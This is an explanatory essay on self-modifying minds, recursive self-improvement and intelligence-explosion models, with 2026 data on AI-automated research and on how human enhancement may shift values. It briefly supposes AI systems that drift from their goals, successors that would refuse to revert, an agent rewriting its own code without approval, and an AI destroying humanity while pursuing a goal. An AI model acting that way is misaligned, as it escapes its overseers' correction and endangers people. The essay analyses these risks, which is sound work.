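# Self-modifying minds and the intelligence explosion: can an AI or an enhanced human change its own mind safely?

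## What it means for a mind to modify itself

A mind modifies itself when it deliberately changes the machinery by which it thinks or values, or has someone else change it. Humans can change their brains only crudely, chiefly through drugs and surgery, but a computer program that can read and rewrite its own code can make much more exact changes. People who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) care about self-modification because a mind able to edit itself might become far more capable, and the same edits might change what it wants. Self-modification also matters for humans if medicine or computing ever makes large changes to a human mind practical.

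Most of the ways minds change don't meet the definition of self-modification. Aging and strokes are excluded because they aren't deliberate. Learning French is deliberate, but it is also excluded, for a less obvious reason.

### Learning and self-modification

The mathematical theory of agents offers a precise distinction between learning and self-modification. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) use a standard model in which an agent takes an action at each time step and receives a percept, which is its sensory or other input. The agent's history is the full record of its actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history. An agent that learns may act differently on Tuesday than it did on Monday while following the same policy, because the policy already specified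 what to do on Tuesday given Monday's experience. Everitt and colleagues therefore do not count standard learning algorithms as self-modifying, even though the algorithms' responses to a given situation change as they learn.

To represent self-modification, the paper splits each action into two parts:

aₜ = (ǎₜ, πₜ₊₁)

Here ǎₜ acts on the outside world, and πₜ₊₁ is the policy the agent will follow from the next step on. An agent that always picks the policy it already has never modifies itself. A second version of the model replaces πₜ₊₁ with a utility function, uₜ₊₁, which scores histories between 0 and 1 according to how good they are. An agent in this version can change its own goals, which changes its behaviour.

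The model is idealised because it lets the agent make any change at any moment. It is also looser than the definition above because it doesn't require the change to be intentional. Everitt and colleagues include among their examples a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer, which alters its future policy. Under the definition above, the rover modified itself only if it intended the change.

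Brains fit the scheme less well than programs do. A brain stores what it learns by changing the connections between its cells, and it thinks with those same connections, so it has no separate code that learning leaves untouched. The workable test for a brain is whether a change comes through experience, by way of the brain's own learning processes, which makes it learning, or from acting directly on the tissue or on those processes, which makes it self-modification. In *Saving Machines From Themselves*, the philosopher Peter Suber (2002) used depth as his measure instead, and declined to say on which side education falls. He observed that schooling and habit can create ways of thinking that no later schooling will remove, though surgery reaches structures that schooling and habit cannot.

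Depth is a second useful measure of a modification. Caffeine is a shallow modification in Suber's sense. A deep one would let people switch off their hearing as easily as they close their eyes, or see at a glance that there are two hundred coins on a table. Deep modifications vary in precision, from crude ones like brain surgery to the exact changes that reprogramming can make.

### Copies and successors

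An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a running computer copy of a particular human brain. None exists. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, groups uploads and AIs as "digital minds", minds that run on a computer. Self-modification is easier for them largely because software is easy to copy.

Copying by itself modifies nothing. Two identical uploads have the machinery that one had before. But copying makes experiments cheap. Sotala describes a digital mind that makes thousands or even millions of copies of itself, changes each in a different way, tests them over a long period and deletes those whose changes did harm or made no difference. (What the copies would think of this is another matter. Suber imagines a machine, Hal 1.0, that tries out a change on a copy, Hal 1.1, after which each wants to erase the other.)

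Hal 1.0 has not changed, so strictly speaking it has not modified itself. Hal 1.1 is its successor, a word that covers both the mind that exists after a modification and a new mind built to carry on the old one's work. Shanahan (2011) uses the word just as broadly. The two cases should not be separated more than necessary, because they share a risk. On the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI risk, readers asked petersalib whether an AI that builds a new system differs from one that alters its own code. He replied that either way, the new AI might not share the old one's goals, and would then not want to go back.

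### Five cases

A student chooses to take a statistics course, which changes her brain so that she reasons differently about medical tests. This is still learning, because the change came through lectures and exercises and the brain's ordinary ways of absorbing what they teach. It would still be learning if a course changed her values, as a seminar on ethics might by persuading her to become a vegetarian.

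Suppose a patient takes a drug for low mood. The drug acts directly on brain chemistry rather than through experience or argument, and the patient takes it in order to feel and think differently, so this is self-modification, though a reversible and fairly shallow kind. It still counts if a doctor prescribes the drug, since the definition includes changes that a mind has someone else make. If a nurse slips the same drug into the patient's tea, the drug still modifies the patient's mind, but this isn't self-modification because the patient didn't consent.

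Running an upload at 1,000 times normal speed changes only its hardware. The upload experiences almost three years in one day of clock time, but each thought follows from the last exactly as it would at normal speed. Sotala accordingly lists speed among the hardware advantages of digital minds, separately from self-improvement. The advantage can still be large. Sotala calculates that a mind running just 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month on them every year. Speed also gives ordinary learning more time to change the mind, so an upload that has lived for centuries may have drifted far from the person it copied, even if nobody has edited it.

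The standard example of self-modification is an AI agent (a program that pursues a task through a series of its own actions) rewriting its own code. The purest version is the Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that Everitt and colleagues use as an illustration. It may rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. For present-day agents, it matters which code is rewritten. Such an agent usually consists of a trained neural network and a surrounding program that feeds the network instructions, keeps its notes and runs its tools. Rewriting the network's numerical settings changes how the agent thinks, and rewriting the surrounding program can too. Adding a fact to the notes is closer to learning than to self-modification.

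The last case is a laboratory that uses one model to train the next, for instance by having the old model write practice problems and grade the new model's answers. This is not self-modification, because the old model is unchanged and people chose the whole procedure. However, the new model is a successor if the laboratory means it to take over the old one's work, and the old model's grading may have shaped the new one's aims. The more decisions the old model makes itself, such as which data to use and which behaviour to reward, the closer the case comes to a mind rebuilding itself through a successor.

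### Enhancement, values and drift

An enhancement is a change meant to raise a human mind's ability, whether the mind is biological or uploaded. Running an upload faster does not count as an enhancement. If the patient with low mood only wanted to feel well again, he has modified himself without enhancing himself. An upload would have more options. Sotala notes that it could alter its simulated neurons to imitate the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic engineering.

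A mind's values are what it would choose to bring about, including on reflection. Reflection matters because people want many things they would rather not want. Suber borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as an alcoholic's desire to drink, and second-order desires, such as her desire to be rid of that desire. If she values sobriety on reflection, a treatment that removed the craving would serve her values without changing them. But Suber expects self-modification to favour whichever desire is stronger. A drinker whose craving outweighs the wish to stop could use the same technique to remove the guilt.

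It can be hard to tell from outside whether a modification has changed a mind's values or only its abilities. Everitt and colleagues point out that, at least in the standard model without self-modification, every policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives the highest score whenever the latest action agrees with the policy. Observed behaviour is therefore consistent with many different goals, and a change in behaviour could mean new goals or the same goals pursued with more or less skill.

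Value drift is a change in a mind's values that its earlier self would not have endorsed. Two of Suber's examples show why the definition needs the earlier self's endorsement. In one, a machine looks for the secret of joy and concludes that tranquillity is better, which Suber classes as learning. In the other, a machine sets out to become less narcissistic and ends up wanting to get its way at other people's expense, by violence if necessary. Drift can also build up over a series of steps, none of which looks like a mistake to the mind that takes it. A machine revises its code to pursue one desire, the revision leaves it with a second desire, and the revisions it makes to pursue the second produce a third. Suber calls this "desire surfing" and sees no reason why it should stop, or why every desire acquired along the way should be harmless. People change in a milder way without any technology,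 and many contented adults have become what their younger selves would have deplored.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) introduced the terms "Friendly" and "unFriendly" for AI systems whose actions benefit humans and those whose actions harm them. An introductory article, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), gave the murderous machines of Hollywood films as examples of unfriendly AI. These examples are a little misleading, because a powerful mind is unfriendly if pursuing its values is disastrous for humans, whether or not it bears them any malice. Yudkowsky mentions an AI asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture. It turns the solar system into computing hardware to do so, killing humanity in the process.

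### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for worrying about self-modification takes three premises.

1. A mind able to modify itself could become far more capable.
2. Modifications made without understanding how the mind holds its values are likely to change them.
3. A far more capable mind with changed values is likely to do great harm.

Careless self-modification therefore risks an unfriendly outcome, even when it starts from a decent human.

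The first premise relies on recursive self-improvement, which is self-modification in which each gain in ability helps to make the next. In Sotala's example, an AI improves its ability to recognise patterns, then uses that ability to notice inefficiencies elsewhere in itself. Correcting them frees processing time, which it spends on finding more. If the process runs fast and far enough, it leads to an intelligence explosion, a term Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use for a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far beyond the abilities of humanity as a whole. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than humans at designing machines would set off such a process.

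The second premise relies on Suber's argument that manipulating the parts of a brain is easier than understanding a brain, so precise tools will probably arrive long before anyone knows precisely what to do with them. He expects much the same of machines. A program could probably work out how to enlarge its own memory, but to make its jokes funnier it would have to use trial and error, which he considers about as safe as trial and error in brain surgery. Suber was mostly concerned with the damage a mind might do to itself and whether others may step in to prevent it, while the argument here concerns damage to everyone else.

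Sotala's version of the third premise is that human preferences are complex and poorly understood, and that only a narrow range of possible goals, if achieved by a powerful mind, may lead to a world humans would like.

The conclusion applies only to modifications made without understanding. It leaves open whether a mind that understood how it holds its values could change itself safely. It also applies only when the same mind has both the power and the altered values. A person whose values change but who remains as weak as everyone else is a problem mainly for friends and family. Starting out decent does not by itself protect against the danger, because under the second premise the modification may alter that decency.

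Yudkowsky and others worked most of this out for AI first. After the 2001 book, Yudkowsky wrote a chapter for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2008) and had a long dispute with the economist Robin Hanson over how fast any such explosion would be, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Yudkowsky's essay "Growing Up is Hard" discusses how difficult it is to improve human brains without disturbing people's values. He had already considered in 2001 whether an uploaded human should become the first superintelligence, and answered that, in an ideal world, one would still want a Friendly AI to go first. Contributors to web forums took up the question between 2009 and 2016. Some thought uploads were the safer route because an upload has human values from the start. Others replied that nobody would know how to make an upload more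 intelligent without disturbing its preferences. In one scenario from these debates, uploads arrive before AI and breed cleverer versions of themselves by artificial selection.

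## Whether self-modification leads to an intelligence explosion

In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

"Unquestionably" is too strong. The argument makes it plausible that each machine can build a better one, but it leaves open how much better. Suppose the second machine adds half of the first machine's ability, the third adds a quarter, the fourth an eighth, and so on. Every machine builds a better one, but none reaches twice the ability of the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) raises the same difficulty from an economic perspective. Machines that can do all of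 AI research need not set off an explosion if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers split the argument into premises in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), so that critics can say which one they reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

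1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades, so his conclusion could be true even if the process were too slow for most people to call it an explosion.

Each premise also carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources, a general lack of interest or a deliberate ban. The qualification makes the premises easier to believe, but it also makes the conclusion less useful as a forecast, because the argument could still be sound even if governments banned AI research next year and the ban held forever.

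The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers thinks the step is safe to assume if they use an "extendible method", one that yields more intelligent systems as people get better at it. Programming and machine learning probably qualify. Ordinary reproduction doesn't, since getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is doubtful because a better scan gives a more faithful copy of the same person. Uploads might therefore satisfy the first premise without supporting the second, unless somebody finds another way to improve them, such as breeding variants.

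The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes a version in which an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If a designer that is 10% cleverer produces designs that are 10% cleverer, the steps don't shrink, and enough of them will reach any given level of intelligence. The machines in the earlier example violate the thesis.

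Chalmers also worried that successive machines could become steadily better at designing machines while hardly improving in other fields, such as medicine or politics. Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility as a "narrow" acceleration, which they consider more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would be strongest in fields where a computer can check answers quickly, such as software and mathematics.

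### Speed and intelligence

Chalmers separates an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines think faster without thinking any better. Suppose that AI researchers, themselves running on computers, need two years of work to double the speed of computers. On the new machines they do the same amount of work in one year, then in half a year, then in three months. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

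so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. After three and a half years the researchers run at eight times their original speed, and at four years their speed has no finite value. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces this model to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Ord treats it as a toy. Each doubling of chip speed has needed more labour and more capital than the last, new factories take time to build, and physics sets a limit somewhere.

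Even without those obstacles, a speed explosion would not be enough for the argument, because a mouse that thinks a thousand times faster still has only a mouse's intelligence. But speed can lead to greater intelligence, since faster researchers have more time to work out how to build better minds. An upload can also be sped up without modifying itself.

A similar distinction matters for the economic models that now dominate the subject. Many track the efficiency of AI, meaning how much work a given amount of computing can do. As Ord points out, this describes an explosion of labour, in which the same computers run more and more copies of an equally able researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines capability separately, as the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform. Gains in efficiency then act like growth in the number of automated researchers.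 On their own, these gains eventually stall because the tasks AI can't do limit further progress.

### Returns on ability

A simple equation shows what is at stake in the size of the steps:

dI/dt = kI^r

Here, I is a mind's ability, dI/dt is how fast that ability grows, and k sets how fast the process starts. The exponent r measures how strongly ability feeds back into improvement. When I doubles, the rate of improvement is multiplied by 2^r, which is about 1.4 if r is 0.5, exactly 2 if r is 1, and about 2.8 if r is 1.5.

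Let I equal 1 at the start and k equal 0.1 per year. All three minds begin by improving at the same rate, and for some years they would be hard to tell apart.

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

The formulas behind the columns are (1 + 0.05t)², e^(0.1t) and 1/(1 − 0.05t)², where t is the number of years. The denominator of the last formula reaches zero at year 20.

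Any r above 1 gives a curve that reaches infinity after 1/((r − 1)k) years, but not every such curve is alarming. With r at 1.1 and k at 0.1, the curve takes a century to reach infinity, and after 20 years ability stands at 9.3, not far above the 7.4 of ordinary exponential growth. Whether r exceeds 1 determines the curve's eventual shape, but the people living through it would care just as much about how far r exceeds 1 and how large k is.

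The exponent combines two opposing effects. A more able mind does more research, but the easy improvements go first. Ord shows how they combine by starting from a standard economic model of innovation, due to Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is now the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With human researchers, L grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and A is the AI's efficiency, then L grows in proportion to A. Substituting this into the equation gives A a total exponent of r = 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.

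The equation treats improvement as continuous, while real AI systems improve in steps, as one model replaces another. Ord proves that this matters. If each trip round the loop takes at least some minimum time, ability can grow astonishingly fast but can't reach infinity by any fixed date. Take the mind with r = 1.5 and let it improve just once a year by the amount the equation gives. After 20 years its ability is about 53. To get a true infinity the steps themselves must shorten fast enough, as they do in Solomonoff's series. (Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real infinity. It marks a date before which something the model leaves out must take over.)

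Yudkowsky's 2013 paper uses a nuclear chain reaction to illustrate why the time per step matters. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first human-made nuclear chain reaction. Each neutron produced on average 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons came late, from the further decay of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately by fission had given the same factor on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky adds that uranium atoms aren't intelligent and that he isn't arguing by analogy.

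### Evidence about the exponent

The most direct estimates come from the history of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared growth in software efficiency with growth in research labour in three subfields. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark, who work at the large AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic respectively.

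Chan and colleagues also use the letter r, but for the ratio λ/β instead of the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both quantities cross 1 when λ equals β. The central estimates of the ratio run from 1.2 to 1.9, which suggests that fully automated AI research would speed itself up. But the 90% intervals are wide, and in two of the three subfields they include values below 1. One interval runs from 0.38 to 2.7.

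Chan and colleagues use the averages, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to calculate how fast software might improve if AI did all the research and nothing else ran short. Each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took four and a half months, progress would reach ten times its present pace after about a year and a half.

A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Jones's model puts λ at 1 or below, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The ratio of λ to β can be estimated from steady past growth more reliably than either number alone, but the speed of the takeoff depends on their difference. If both were halved, the ratio would stay the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17.

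Chan and colleagues give further reasons to doubt the estimates. Computing power grew quickly over the period they cover, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from bigger machines, which would make r too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which could make r too low. Research labour is measured by counting the people who publish papers in the field, which could bias r in either direction.

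Bottlenecks could also stop an explosion that the returns alone would permit. AI researchers need computing power for their experiments. Nobody knows yet whether these experiments must grow in step with the largest models, but if they must, the limited data available suggest that better software couldn't drive an explosion by itself. Training runs are also slow and can take three months or more. Some parts of the work may resist improvement. If two necessary stages of training each use half of the computing time, an AI that cut one stage's time to zero would only double the overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until the remaining bottlenecks ease.

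### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Even if the returns are high, a single mind won't necessarily get far ahead, because everyone else may be improving too. This was the main issue in Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 debate on the blog they shared.

Hanson pictured an economy in which firms and laboratories make many small advances, then sell, copy or steal them, so a leader's progress also helps its rivals. He asked why a mind that improved itself should do better alone than with access to everybody else's work. One of his test cases was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted better tools partly so that his team could use them to make still better tools. The tools spread around the world, but they did not give his team control of it.

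Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak because Engelbart's tools sped up a small part of the work and left the brains doing the rest unchanged. An AI could improve the part that does the thinking. Yudkowsky also doubted that rival AIs with different designs could use each other's improvements as easily as firms share a new machine. If they couldn't, one AI's small lead could become very large.

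In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky tried to turn the dispute into a question that evidence could answer, which was how large the returns are when a mind reinvests its ability in improving itself. In one of the three positions he laid out, an "intelligence fizzle," each further unit of improvement takes exponentially more work. If the return is the natural logarithm of the effort, 100 units of work yield a gain of 4.61. Reinvesting that gain raises the total gain to 4.65, and reinvesting again changes almost nothing.

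In an "intelligence combustion", growth stays roughly exponential, as world economic growth has been for decades, with billions of clever people inventing things and reinvesting the proceeds. AIs gradually raise the growth rate, perhaps until the economy doubles every month to every year, but no single AI contributes more than a small fraction of the total. Yudkowsky attributes this view to Hanson but does not claim that Hanson agreed with the description.

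Yudkowsky defended the idea of an "intelligence explosion". Agriculture, science and computers made people more productive, but people could not use those gains to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. He argued that an AI could make the equivalent changes to itself, so its growth should be sharply faster than ours. He also argued from human ancestry that each gain in intelligence is not much harder than the last, since evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this argument "incredibly oversimplified". Even a careful version would need a further argument that what is easy for natural selection is also easy for an engineer.

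The AI industry has so far looked more like Hanson's picture, with several closely matched companies and methods that spread between them. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly released models trail the best closed ones by about four months. But this doesn't settle the dispute, because a lead of a few months matters more as progress speeds up. At ten times today's pace, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at the current rate. The leader could then pull away even if all of Hanson's improvers were growing, unless ideas also spread ten times faster.

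### Measurements from inside the AI companies

AI systems now do much of the work of AI research, and some AI companies publish figures on it, so evidence about an intelligence explosion no longer has to come from fossils and economic history. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development that its model Claude "leads", with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led.

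These figures measure shares of work, not speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly, the remaining 74% would still take as long as before, so the same research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that growing AI participation doesn't by itself show that each improvement helps to produce the next. Published tests have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from reproducing about 20% of the results in a set of research papers in 2024 to mastering the test fifteen months later. Reproducing research is a prerequisite for doing original research, but is much easier.

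METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the speed of progress more directly by examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR concluded that, on clearly specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Most of that came from AI helping human researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

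A doubling of pace is a large effect, but it isn't yet an explosion. If AI made research twice as fast and the resulting models made it no faster still, progress would settle at the new rate. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask what it would take for acceleration to sustain itself with no extra people or computers. They multiply the three links of the loop:

return to research × research gained per point of capability × points of capability gained from better algorithms > 1

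They set the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort put into them have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, and making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself.

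The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's staff estimated that one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues compared that gain with the index's 16-point rise since early 2025, when they could find no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, but they think fourfold is very likely too high. They also think the gain per point has been rising.

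The comparison of 9% with 15% is sensitive to the assumed return to research, which Cunningham and colleagues set at 1. Chan and colleagues put a similar ratio between 1.2 and 1.9, although the two groups count inputs differently. A return of 1.4 would lower the threshold from 15% to 11%, and a return of 1.9 would lower it to 8%, which the 9% already exceeds. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues interpret the same work as showing that the threshold has not been crossed but is probably getting closer.

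People also disagree about how much faster staff work speeds up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a gain in staff productivity roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and estimates that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. On that view, a true fourfold gain would nearly double progress, which is a reason to doubt that the gain was fourfold.

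Another METR study, reported by The Decoder, tested AI agents on a problem where humans had already found the easy improvements. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times faster. Human contributors needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1%, much of it spent on ideas that failed. METR let six AI models start from a recent record, with budgets of up to $10,000, and they added little. The contest shows diminishing returns, but it is too small to show how quickly returns diminish in AI research as a whole.

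### Building a successor and changing oneself

All these figures describe AI systems that help people build successors, not a mind editing itself. This makes no difference to the growth equation, which depends only on whether gains in one round make the next round easier. Ord counts both as recursive self-improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a test that also covers both. The successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and the same must be true of each later successor.

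The difference does affect how long each round takes and who can interrupt it. A successor that needs a new training run may take months, and staff at the company that would train it can decline to do so. An agent that rewrites the program around its own neural network can finish a round much sooner and might not need anyone's approval, though it may also run out of useful changes sooner. Evidence that the training route is speeding up shows that AI can contribute to making better AI, but not how much an AI could gain by working on itself alone.

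The measurements carry over even less well to human minds. Software researchers can try a change, measure the result and keep what works within days. Nobody can do that with a living brain, and an upload would have the brain's complex connections in digital form, with no design documents to explain them. An upload might still take part in an explosion by doing AI research, or by being copied in large numbers. Hanson modelled an economy in which no one is more intelligent than people alive today, but computers running uploads replace skilled workers, and found that it could double in size within months.

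## Why enhancing a mind may change what it values

The growth equation describes a mind's ability but not its values. An enhanced human could follow the steepest curve in the table and still care about the same people and causes as before, and the extra ability might then be a good thing. But if the second premise is right, changes made without understanding are likely to alter a mind's values, so nobody can count on those values staying the same.

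Human brains are a good place to test the idea that enhancing a mind may change its values, because doctors already alter brains and nobody understands how brains hold values. The best-known argument for the idea, in Yudkowsky's essay "Growing Up is Hard" (2009), is based on how brains evolved.

### Parts that fit each other

One plan for making people cleverer is to enlarge the frontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that handles planning and much of social judgement. It is unusually large in humans compared with other apes. If a larger frontal cortex helped to turn an ape into a person, a larger one still might produce something better than a person. Yudkowsky uses Williams syndrome to explain what could go wrong.

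People with Williams syndrome lack a short stretch of chromosome 7. As children they often talk early, in complex sentences and with a large vocabulary, and they don't show the usual fear of adult strangers. They also struggle with simple problems about shapes, and some never learn basic arithmetic. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon, whose book *The Symbolic Species* Yudkowsky draws on, pointed out that the back of their cortex is smaller than normal but their frontal lobes are not, so the frontal lobes are large only in proportion to the rest. Deacon thinks frontal signals, including those behind some social emotions, have more influence because the competing signals are weaker.

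On this account, a change in the brain's proportions altered motives as well as skills. A child who approaches every stranger as a friend wants something that other children don't. Enlarging a normal frontal cortex would also change those proportions.

The example shows only that this could happen. The missing stretch of chromosome contains more than two dozen genes, and one of them might affect sociability directly, regardless of the brain's proportions. Some readers of the essay suggested that people with the syndrome talk well because talking is the one skill they practise, though practice would hardly explain their lack of fear. Their speech also contains more grammatical errors than a casual listener notices.

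Yudkowsky's general argument, which doesn't depend on Williams syndrome, is that natural selection tested each part of the brain only alongside the other parts as they then were. Testing makes a system robust in the conditions it has met, but not necessarily in others. A brain copes easily with the loss of a single neuron, but a drug, a tumour or lack of sleep can bring on psychosis, and researchers have had great trouble finding the chemical imbalance behind it.

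This also explains why Yudkowsky expects later changes to be riskier than the first. The first change is made to a kind of brain that thousands of generations have tested, but by the sixth the brain is one nobody has ever had, and the new change must work alongside the five earlier ones. Six changes make 15 pairs that could interfere with each other, and twenty make 190. Yudkowsky gives no figures for the risk, but invented ones show how much it matters whether the risk rises with each change. If each change has a 5% chance of doing serious damage, a person has about a 74% chance of getting through six unharmed. If the risk starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points with each change, that chance is about 31%.

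An upload could try each change on a copy and return to a backup if the copy went mad. Yudkowsky doubts that this would catch everything, because some kinds of madness might take a long time to appear, and a mind whose goals shifted only slightly with each change might not notice. He thinks it would be better to adjust each part together with the five things that depend on it and the twenty that depend on those, but that would require understanding the brain far better than any human does.

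### Why people are not already cleverer

Yudkowsky (1996) drew a related conclusion from evolution in *Algernon's Law*, claiming that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." (Algernon is the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*.) If a simple mutation could make people much cleverer without any drawback, it would probably have appeared and spread long ago. An enhancement that looks easy therefore probably has a drawback that nobody has noticed.

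Yudkowsky nevertheless wrote the essay as a guide to enhancing intelligence by neurosurgery, and he was willing to accept the drawback. He proposed stimulating one emotion continuously, so that the brain would devote more neurons to the abilities that emotion draws on and fewer to others. He guessed that frustration draws on the ability to find new combinations, and despair on the ability to search for causes. These pairings were speculation, but if anything like them is true, nobody could strengthen the ability without also changing the feelings. A woman who became inventive through years of artificial frustration might no longer want what she wanted when she volunteered.

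Yudkowsky said engineers should know his law by heart, like Murphy's, even though it has exceptions. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) worked out when those exceptions occur. They advise anyone planning an enhancement to ask why people have not already evolved it, a question they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. They accept three kinds of answer.

An enhancement that would have done more harm than good in the past may be worthwhile now because the tradeoffs have changed. The brain makes up 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, and about 60% in newborns. A brain that needed more energy could have been fatal when food was scarce, but today its owner could eat more. The birth canal also limited the size of babies' heads, but surgeons can now deliver babies by caesarean section. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore see no evolutionary objection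 to a treatment that slightly prolonged brain growth in infancy. They are more cautious about stimulants that reduce the need for sleep, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands its other functions.

**Value discordance.** People want things that don't help them leave descendants, such as contraception. Bostrom and Sandberg imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. A very compassionate hunter-gatherer might have spared enemies who later came back, and would have been worse at threatening revenge. Those effects explain why humans didn't evolve to be kinder, but the rest of society might welcome them.

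**Evolutionary restrictions.** Natural selection could not produce some improvements. No animal can grow silicon chips. Removing the appendix would probably have helped our ancestors, but a smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so natural selection could not gradually shrink it away. Others need more time, since a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 230,000 years to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population.

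If none of these answers fits, Bostrom and Sandberg expect the enhancement to fail or backfire. If nobody knows whether one fits, they advise great caution, though good results in trials or in animals can still justify going ahead. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe kept the three answers, slightly renamed, in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021). They suggested that a gift for abstract reasoning might now be worth having even if it left less cortex for handling smells or landmarks.

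The question is useful for finding hidden drawbacks, but it is a poor test of whether an enhancement would preserve a person's values. The compassion drug passes, even though its purpose is to change what people care about. A treatment that prolonged brain growth could also pass and still produce adults with different loyalties. Natural selection never favoured brains that keep the same values through a redesign, because no brain ever went through one. So an enhancement that meets the challenge may be safe for a person's health, but the second premise remains just as worrying.

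### How much change a brain can take

Several readers of "Growing Up is Hard" thought that Yudkowsky had made brains sound too fragile. One cited the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano, who considers robustness fundamental to living things. Cells and organs do keep working across wide variations in the chemicals around them. But this helps enhancement less than it seems to, because a system that resists accidental disturbance will also resist a deliberate one. An engineer may have to make a large change to get any effect, and a large change is more likely to take the system outside the range in which it is robust.

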